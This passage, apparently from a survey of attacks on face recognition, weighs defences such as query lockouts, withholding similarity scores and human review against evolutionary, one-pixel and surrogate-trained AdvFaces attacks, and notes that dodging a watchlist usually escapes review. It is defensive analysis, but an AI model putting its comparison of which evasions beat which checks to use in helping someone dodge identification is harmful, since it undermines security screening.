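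Limiting queries makes search attacks impractical. The evolutionary search by Dong and colleagues still left heavy noise after 1,000 queries, so a lockout after ten failed attempts would stop it long before the image looked normal. Withholding similarity scores blocks the attack by Kim and colleagues and hinders one-pixel searches. Neither measure affects an AdvFaces mask, which the attacker prepares on a surrogate model and submits once.

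Human reviewers would notice a grid of black lines, a sticker on the forehead or face paint. They can also catch impersonations that use invisible noise, because the photograph still shows the attacker's face, which a reviewer can compare with the target's. Redrawn faces could defeat this check if they also look like the target to people. Review helps much less against dodging, because when a watchlist search finds no match, there is usually no reason for anyone to review it.
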